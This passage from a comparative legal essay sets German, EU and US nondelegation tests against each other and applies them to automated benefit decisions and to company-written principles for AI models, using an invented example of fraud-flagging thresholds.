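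Congress also lacks the veto that Parliament and the Council can reserve over delegated acts. American statutes once gave each chamber of Congress a similar power, but the Supreme Court declared this unconstitutional in 1983, as Schütze recounts. To end the tariffs against the President's will, Congress would have had to pass a new law with a majority large enough to override his veto. Delegating a power is riskier when it is hard to take back, so American judges have good reason to insist on clear words.

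### What makes a test sharp

People who call one test sharper than another may mean any of three things:

- **Named criteria:** judges state what they look at.
- **Sorting:** a lawyer who knows the criteria and the earlier cases can predict which of two similar powers will survive.
- **Required detail:** someone drafting an enabling law can work out how much it must contain.

A test can score well on one of these and badly on another. The scores in this table are rough judgements based on the decided cases.

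| Test | Named criteria | Sorting | Required detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentiality doctrine | Good on severity, weaker on the other factors | Good for familiar measures, poor for new ones | Good, because detail rises with severity |
| Meroni doctrine | Fair, because nobody has defined "wide" discretion | Poor | Fair, because there must be enough for a court to review |
| Article 290 TFEU | Fair on fundamental rights, poor on political choices | Fair for clear interferences, otherwise poor | Fair, because the treaty lists what to define but gives no scale |
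| Intelligible principle | Fair | Poor, because almost everything passes | Fair on paper, because wider powers need more guidance |
| Major questions doctrine | Fair, but without thresholds | Poor | Poor, because Congress needs clear words more than detail |

The intelligible principle scores low for sorting because the Court has upheld every federal statute it has reviewed under that test since 1935. A lawyer can therefore predict with great confidence that a statute will pass, but the test still doesn't separate acceptable delegations from unacceptable ones.

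The German test has worked well on some close pairs. Parliament had to set the conditions for expulsion but not for repeating a year, and it had to decide on sex education but not on spelling. The case of the teacher's headscarf was harder, and the judges split five to three. In the EU, the Court let ESMA ban short selling on its own but required the Commission's endorsement for bank resolution schemes, and it gave no general rule to explain the difference. Under Article 290, the sea borders decision and Europol's list of countries are fairly easy to tell apart by their immediate effects on people. However, two EU courts disagreed about hardship allowances in emissions trading.

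### Why the European tests may be sharper

The best argument for the European tests is that German judges have a stated measure, which is how severely a rule interferes with a right. In 2022, for example, the US Supreme Court blocked a workplace vaccine mandate that would have affected 84 million Americans, and the judges disagreed about whether a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" covered it. A German court would probably have started with the employees' right to physical integrity, then examined how much pressure the rule put on them and how precisely a statute had to authorise that pressure. Judges would then have the same questions to answer, though they could still disagree about the answers.

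The measure also helps legislators draft statutes. More severe interferences require more detailed statutes, and German judges have sometimes named the items that belong in them, such as the types of selection criteria for medical students or the datasets that police software may search. In the tariff case, the Court held that two words in an old law were not enough. Congress could infer from other tariff laws what a sufficient clause looks like, but the Court did not say which limits a new one had to contain.

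In Germany, controversy alone does not make a matter essential. The EU General Court took the same view when it upheld the nuclear criteria. American judges, however, count "economic and political significance", and political significance is hard to predict. An agency could adopt a rule that seems routine, and a national campaign could make it look major a year later.

*Taking Legality Seriously* (Bloch and Katz 2026) supports part of this argument. It argues that the major questions doctrine has near-exact analogues in Germany and several other countries, where courts apply them routinely, but that the American version lacks clear standards. The paper proposes that a major action that endangers fundamental rights or the political process should always need a clear and specific authorisation. For an action that is merely very large, it proposes that the required clarity should depend on the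 context, including which branch of government is better suited to decide.

Their first category comes close to the German measure of severity, but that measure is less useful for their second. Cancelling 430 billion dollars of student debt relieves the borrowers and restricts nobody's freedom directly. A German court could consider the cost, since serious financial consequences are among its factors, but it would have no scale for judging how much money makes a decision essential.

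Justice Thomas of the U.S. Supreme Court also starts from individual rights. In his dissent in the tariff case, he argued that the ban on delegation covers only rules that set the conditions for taking away life, liberty or property. He would let Congress freely delegate other powers, including those over foreign trade, because he regards importing goods as a privilege. His test depends on the kind of right, while the German test depends mostly on how severely a measure affects it. On his view, Congress could let the President impose a tariff that ruins an importer, but it could not delegate the rule behind a ten-dollar fine.

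### Why they may not be

A court that names its criteria must still decide how much each one counts. According to the Bundestag's research service, the German judges treat their criteria as open and cumulative, and must also weigh the reasons for leaving a matter to parliament against those for leaving it to another branch. Balancing an open list of factors lets a court justify many results. German critics complain that "essential" means whatever the Constitutional Court calls essential. Brett Kavanaugh similarly conceded in 2017, before he joined the Supreme Court, that the major questions test has "a bit of a 'know it when you see it' quality" (quoted by Bloch and Katz).

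The EU tests are even more open to this objection. The notion of "political choices" under Article 290 is nearly circular, and Simoncini finds it unclear which discretionary powers of agencies count as non-political.

The wording of the EU and American tests has also become rather similar. Since the ESMA judgment, an EU agency's powers must be subject to precise conditions and effective judicial review. An American statute that delegates power must set a general policy, boundaries, and standards that allow a court to check the agency's work. Grodin (2015), in *An Internationally Intelligible Principle*, concluded that the United States and the EU had reached the same broad position on delegation. That was before the Banco Popular and *ABLV* judgments, which linked the need for an institution's approval to how much the agency decides. American law has no close equivalent of this rule, though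 the European judges have not stated it very clearly.

There is little evidence for another argument, that the European courts seldom annul anything. The American count is two statutes, but there seems to be no comparable count for Germany or the EU. The leading cases give only a rough idea of how often challengers win, because textbooks favour cases in which the court found something wrong. The challenges to the powers of ESMA and the Single Resolution Board all failed. Under Article 290 and its predecessors, the Court annulled the sea borders decision but upheld the penalties for sheep farmers and Europol's list. The German Court found violations in the cases on expulsion, headscarves, university admissions, emissions and police data.

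The American figure is also misleading, because it covers only statutes. I-CONnect's *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective* calls the intelligible principle "extraordinarily forgiving", but notes that the Court has recently turned to the major questions doctrine. Between 2021 and 2023, the Court blocked a nationwide ban on evictions, the vaccine mandate, the EPA's power plant rule and the debt cancellation without striking down any statute. Including these cases would make the American limits on delegation look much stricter.

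Even a complete count would measure how strict a court is rather than how precise its test is. If judges rarely annul a law, legislators may have learned exactly what the test requires, or the test may be so lenient that hardly any law fails it. The Bavarian and Hamburg laws on university admissions are more informative. They failed in 2017 despite a clear precedent from 1972, so the two parliaments could have followed the test but did not.

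## Applying the tests to decisions by AI systems

Several legal scholars now argue that limits on delegation apply to software, because whoever programs a system for an authority decides questions that an ordinance or an official would otherwise decide.

### Automation as delegation

*An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation* (Hofmann 2021) describes public decision-making as a sequence that runs from the constitution through statutes and executive rules to individual decisions. Software normally replaces or supplements the executive rules, so Hofmann concludes that it functions "for all practical purposes, like administrative rule making". Suppose a statute lets a benefits office check "suspicious" claims, and a programmer decides that three changes of address in a year are suspicious. The code then affects claimants in the same way as a clause in an ordinance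 would.

In his chapter in Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), Hofmann examines what EU law requires of "cyber-delegation", which means giving an authority powers that it will exercise with the help of automated systems. He infers from *Meroni* that the enabling law must settle the essential elements of a decision and may not leave an AI tool to balance basic values. He also derives a duty to keep checking the system and its data after launch. He treats Article 290 as a general standard for what belongs in legislation, although its text covers only the Commission's delegated acts.

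Hofmann wants enabling laws for automated systems to be more detailed than those for human officials, partly because judges need rules outside the computer code to check decisions against. Nobody can ask the EU courts to annul the code itself, because it is not an act of an EU body. People can challenge only the decisions that an authority makes with it.

The comparison with rule-making fits a program with fixed rules better than one that has learned from data. Claimants, journalists and judges can read the text of an ordinance. A trained model can have the same effect, but they would learn almost nothing from reading its millions of numerical weights. Hofmann reads the judgment on air passengers as excluding machine learning only if it leaves people unable to review what data and criteria the system used.

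Langer (2024) argues in *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration* that an authority that automates its decisions delegates them to software companies as well as to algorithms. Hofmann's chapter gives the example of eu-LISA, the agency that manages the EU's border databases, which hired a private consortium to build software that matches fingerprints and faces. According to research he cites, the agency will not have access to the data on which the consortium trains the software, so it cannot check the data for bias. In the scrap metal case, by contrast, the High Authority could have demanded the formulas from Brussels.

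Langer's distinction matters because the remedies differ. An authority can deal with a company's power by contract, for example by insisting on access to the training data and the right to change the software. If the algorithm is too complex for anyone to explain, a contract does not help, and the authority has to give the algorithm a narrower task or use a simpler program.

English law starts from the simpler rule that a decision-maker must not delegate its discretion. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists this among the ordinary duties of public bodies. The courts softened the rule in *Carltona* (1943), which lets civil servants use a minister's powers in the minister's name. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule has become permissive and now facilitates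 extensive delegation within the administration, and concludes that it faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms.

A minister can instruct civil servants, ask them for an explanation and answer for them in parliament, so it is tolerable to treat their decisions as the minister's own. A minister can do much less of this with an opaque program. Sales mentions that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, the main British welfare benefit, to investigate. The English rule also applies to discretion in general and has no scale for separating grave decisions from trivial ones, though the European tests come closer to providing one.

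### A million benefit claims

In an invented example, a benefits office receives a million claims a year, 10,000 of them fraudulent. A program gives each claim a risk score, and the office must choose the score above which it flags a claim.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds missed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest people flagged | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | One in six | One in two |

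Threshold A catches 3,000 more frauds than threshold B but flags 35,000 more honest people. Choosing A therefore means accepting almost twelve additional false suspicions for each additional fraud caught. Deciding which error rates are acceptable involves value judgements (VU Amsterdam, 2021), so a statistician cannot determine from the table alone which threshold is better.

The answer also depends on what happens to the people the program flags. Suppose an average fraud costs 3,000 euros and the office only checks each flagged claim, at 50 euros a check. Threshold A then saves 9 million euros more and costs 1.9 million more. But if the office also stops each flagged person's monthly payment of 300 euros for the two months that a check takes, it withholds 21 million euros more from honest people under A. They eventually get the money back, but some will have missed rent payments by then.

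### Three decisions under four tests

The office uses software to calculate each benefit by a formula, flag claims above the threshold, and stop payments to the people who made those claims. In this example, the legislature has defined who is entitled and how to calculate the amount. Its only provision on fraud is that the office "may take suitable measures against abuse".

The tests need slightly different settings. For the essentiality doctrine and section 35a, the office is German. For *Meroni*, an EU agency pays the benefit, and for Article 290, the Commission supplements an EU law on it. (A real German benefits office would fall under section 31a of the social code, which does not mention discretion. Section 35a makes a more useful comparison because it does.)

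| Test | Calculating the benefit | Choosing the threshold | Stopping payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentiality doctrine | Allowed | Depends on what a flag leads to | Parliament must set the conditions |
| Meroni doctrine | Allowed | Too much discretion without further criteria or an institution's endorsement | Allowed once the law defines conditions that courts can review |
| Article 290 TFEU | Allowed | Uncertain | The legislature probably has to create the power |
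| Section 35a | Allowed if a legal provision permits automation | Does not apply | An official must decide, because the law says "may" |

Under each test, the calculation can be automated, because the legislature has made the important choices and a court can recalculate the result. Such automation also seems to work on a large scale. *Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) reports that Norway has automated more than 70 per cent of applications to its state educational loan fund and most applications for housing benefits. Programmers still have to interpret the law, for example when they decide whether a son who comes home only at weekends belongs to the household. But a tenant who disagrees can take that question to court.

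The results differ for the threshold. Under the essentiality doctrine, whether the office may choose it alone depends on whether a flag leads to a letter asking for payslips or to an empty bank account. In the first case, the office probably could, just as a ministry may set the conditions for repeating a school year. In the second, parliament would have to limit the choice. It could require that at least half of all flags be correct, a condition that B just meets and A clearly fails. It would not need to fix a score, which would become meaningless with the next version of the program.

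*Meroni* has no such scale of severity, so the threshold is a problem even if a flag leads only to a letter. The agency would be weighing public money against the interests of honest claimants, much as the Brussels bodies distributed costs between steel companies when they chose their averages. Since the ESMA judgment, a list of criteria and effective judicial review might be enough to make the power lawful.

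Under Article 290, one can argue both ways. Setting the threshold requires weighing conflicting interests, which counted against the rules for border guards. But the Commission could call it a technical criterion that serves an objective the legislature has already chosen, as it did with nuclear power. If the legislature required half of all flags to be correct, the diesel case would be relevant. The Commission could not then count a flag as correct merely because the file contained a misspelt street name, since this would indirectly change the limit.

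The threshold determines whether 5,000 or 40,000 honest people come under suspicion. Section 35a, the main German rule on automated decisions, does not apply to it because setting the threshold is not a decision addressed to a particular person.

The German doctrine is strictest about stopping payments. Losing the money for food or rent is severe, so a general clause about "suitable measures" is not enough. Parliament would have to say what evidence the office needs and whether a high score counts as evidence. The clause is also too vague under *Meroni*, but a clear and reviewable list of conditions would solve that problem, regardless of how much the recipient needs the money.

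The outcome under Article 290 is harder to predict, because in 1992 the Court let the Commission penalise sheep farmers. However, those farmers had deliberately made false claims, while five out of six people flagged under threshold A have done nothing wrong. A court that compared the two cases would probably regard the power to stop a basic benefit on suspicion as a serious interference, which the legislature must authorise itself.

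Under section 35a, the word "may" means that an official has to decide. If the program stops payments anyway, the office cannot correct the mistake by having somebody sign afterwards. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, it would have to start new proceedings and issue a new decision. But if parliament changed "may" to "must", so that the office had to stop payments above a certain score, the office would have no discretion and a legal provision could permit full automation, with the same effect on the claimants.

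An official's signature also gives little protection if the threshold produces more flags than the staff can handle. At half an hour per file, threshold B requires 5,000 hours a year, or about three officials. Threshold A requires 24,000 hours, or fifteen officials. If the office chooses A but keeps only three officials, they have six minutes for each file. Galetta and Hofmann warn that human discretion can become illusory in this way, because officials rarely have time to search all the databases again themselves. The flag itself might then count as an automated decision, like SCHUFA's score.

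The German doctrine is therefore strictest about stopping payments, and *Meroni* is strictest about the threshold. A legislature that wants to regulate AI should consider both, because the German test is about severity and the *Meroni* test is about discretion.

### Software is not a constitutional body

Neither Article 80(1) nor Article 290 allows anyone to delegate power to a program, so one could object that the tests do not apply to AI. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (Bateman, 2019) argues more generally that public law attributes statutory powers to a human being who bears political and social responsibility, and it advises lawyers to be sceptical about automating those powers until such standards of responsibility are met. German constitutional theory requires an unbroken chain of legitimacy from the people to every exercise of state power, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer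 count a fully automated decision as such an exercise.

But this is a reason to apply the tests more strictly. In the Kalkar case, the Constitutional Court trusted the executive with the safety standard partly because the executive has democratic legitimacy of its own, which a program lacks. If parliament may not leave a decision to a minister, it can hardly leave it to software that the minister has bought. Even when the minister may decide, someone still has to show that the minister, and not the supplier, made the choices in the program.

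This also suggests how to apply the tests without treating software as an officeholder. A court can treat the program's criteria as if the authority had written them as a rule, then examine whether the authority had the power to make that rule. The benefits office would have to defend threshold A as its own policy. It could not defend the threshold by saying that the program had produced it, just as the High Authority could not rely on figures it claimed to be unable to change.

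### Who takes parliament's place for private AI?

The objection is stronger for AI that companies build and sell to the public. Unlike the benefits office, a software company answers to owners and customers rather than to a parliament. Nobody delegated public power to it, and it does not normally need a statute to offer a chatbot.

Sometimes, however, a legislature hands a public task to companies. A 2019 EU directive made online platforms liable for copyright violations in their users' uploads, so platforms use automated filters. This leaves private companies to balance copyright against freedom of expression. When Poland challenged the directive, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that legislation of this kind must contain clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards. Hofmann's chapter in Hofmann and Pflücke notes that the Court considered this need even greater where an automated process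 interferes with freedom of expression. In such cases the legislature must still set the rules, and the company's position is similar to that of an agency.

For general-purpose models, the company writes most of the rules itself. *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its model Claude, distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and decision procedures and relying on its good judgement. The document mainly relies on judgement. It sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, and compares this with trusting experienced professionals without giving them a rigid checklist. It also includes a few "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do.

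In terms of the delegation tests, Anthropic gives its model wide discretion and reserves a few decisions. Its reasons resemble the usual ones for delegation. Anthropic says in its announcement of the document that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It also acknowledges that rules make a model's behaviour more "predictable, transparent, and testable", which is roughly what the judges wanted in *Meroni*. An outside tester can check whether a model ever helps with a forbidden task much more easily than whether it weighed ten considerations well.

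Training adds further discretion that readers of the published principles cannot see. Developers commonly train models on ratings that people or other models give to sample answers. Suppose a user asks whether her failed business was her own fault, and the principles call for both honesty and kindness. If the raters keep preferring the gentler answer, the model learns to give kindness more weight. The raters have then made a choice much like that of the official who picks threshold A.

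Publishing the constitution still helps. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany considers the document a meaningful contribution to transparency, with definitions, examples and ranked priorities. He notes that it even discloses that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users, which is awkward for the company, but he thinks it could have been more transparent. Anthropic writes the principles, trains the model and decides when to amend the text. Publication does not give outsiders the part in these decisions that parliamentary procedure gives the opposition, and users cannot vote the company out.

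Who should fill parliament's role depends on whom the AI affects. If a model gives dull recipes, its users can switch to another one, so the company can decide what kind of recipes it gives. A tenant whom a landlord rejects on a model's advice never chose that model and may not know about it. When the effects on such people are severe, the rules should come from parliament itself or from the EU legislature, which has already set some limits in the AI Act and the GDPR. For cases between these two, a legislature could let companies write the rules but require them to publish the main criteria, announce changes and let outsiders test how the model resolves conflicts between its principles. This would resemble the division of work in the German judgment on police data.

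Companies may reply that legislatures are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. An open formula like the one in the Kalkar case partly meets this objection where the aim is greater safety, but it would not help a developer decide how to weigh honesty against kindness.

### Small decisions that add up

A delegation test can also fail because each decision seems too small to matter. Suppose a flag leads only to a letter that takes two hours to answer. No court would call this a severe interference. Yet under threshold A, honest claimants together spend 80,000 hours a year answering these letters. The number of people affected is one of the German factors, but it was not enough in the spelling case.

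Software makes this problem worse in one respect, because it repeats the same mistakes. If a hundred officials check claims by hand, their mistakes partly cancel out, and someone who meets a suspicious official this year may meet a generous one next year. A program that misreads irregular incomes will flag the same musicians and seasonal workers every year. If the tax office and the job centre buy the same program, those offices will flag the same people too.

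The courts already have two ways of dealing with accumulation. In the passenger and police data cases, they assessed the whole system, including its effects on people it never flagged. In the climate case, the German Court added up the yearly emissions and considered what would be left. A judge could similarly review the choice of threshold together with every use of the score, rather than starting with a single letter. Hofmann's comparison with rule-making is most useful here, because a rule affects everyone it applies to.

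The method is limited because a judge may still look at each step separately, as in the case about Europol's list of countries, and because no court has said how to weigh hours of paperwork against the loss of a home.

### Rules and single cases

The essentiality doctrine and Article 290 mainly determine who may make general rules. Many worries about AI concern single cases, such as a program that misjudges one mother's claim. Having an elected legislature set the program's threshold would not protect her from that error.

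Galetta and Hofmann insist on this separation between the legality of a system and the legality of the individual decisions made with its help. Bad decisions may be a sign that the system is unlawful, but a flaw in the system does not by itself make a decision wrong. They want a fairly detailed legal basis for the system and, for each decision, reasons that explain in particular what information and data the authority used.

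Section 35a, Article 22 of the GDPR and the conditions for reviewing passenger data deal with individual cases, so they supplement the delegation tests. Galetta and Hofmann doubt, though, that discretion can separate what a program may decide from what it may not, because they consider it almost impossible to distinguish real discretion from the other ways legal language leaves a result open. A statute's wording often settles the matter more easily than they suggest, as "may" does in the example. But they are right that it does not capture the choices programmers make when they turn an open term into code.

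### Questions for sorting AI decisions

Together, the tests give a legislator or judge seven questions to ask about an AI system. The answers will not always support the same conclusion.

1. **What is the worst the rules allow the system to do to a person?** The more severe this is, the more the legislature must settle itself, even if the authority promises restraint.
2. **Which conflicting interests does the system trade off, and who chose the balance?** If the answer is a supplier or a set of old files, a body with the power to make that choice has to make it again.
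3. **Could a court check the result against criteria outside the software?** If not, the law leaves too much open, however accurate the program may be.
4. **What does the system do to everyone it covers, over several years?** This prevents an authority from dividing a serious measure into harmless steps.
5. **Can the system change its criteria or their weights after approval?** If it can, people must review the changes before they take effect, and for some uses the law should exclude such systems.
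6. **Does the person who signs have the time, information and authority to refuse?** If not, the law should treat the decision as fully automated.
7. **Can the people affected find out what happened and challenge it?** If secrecy makes this impossible, the authority should at least publish its general criteria and let an independent body examine the cases.
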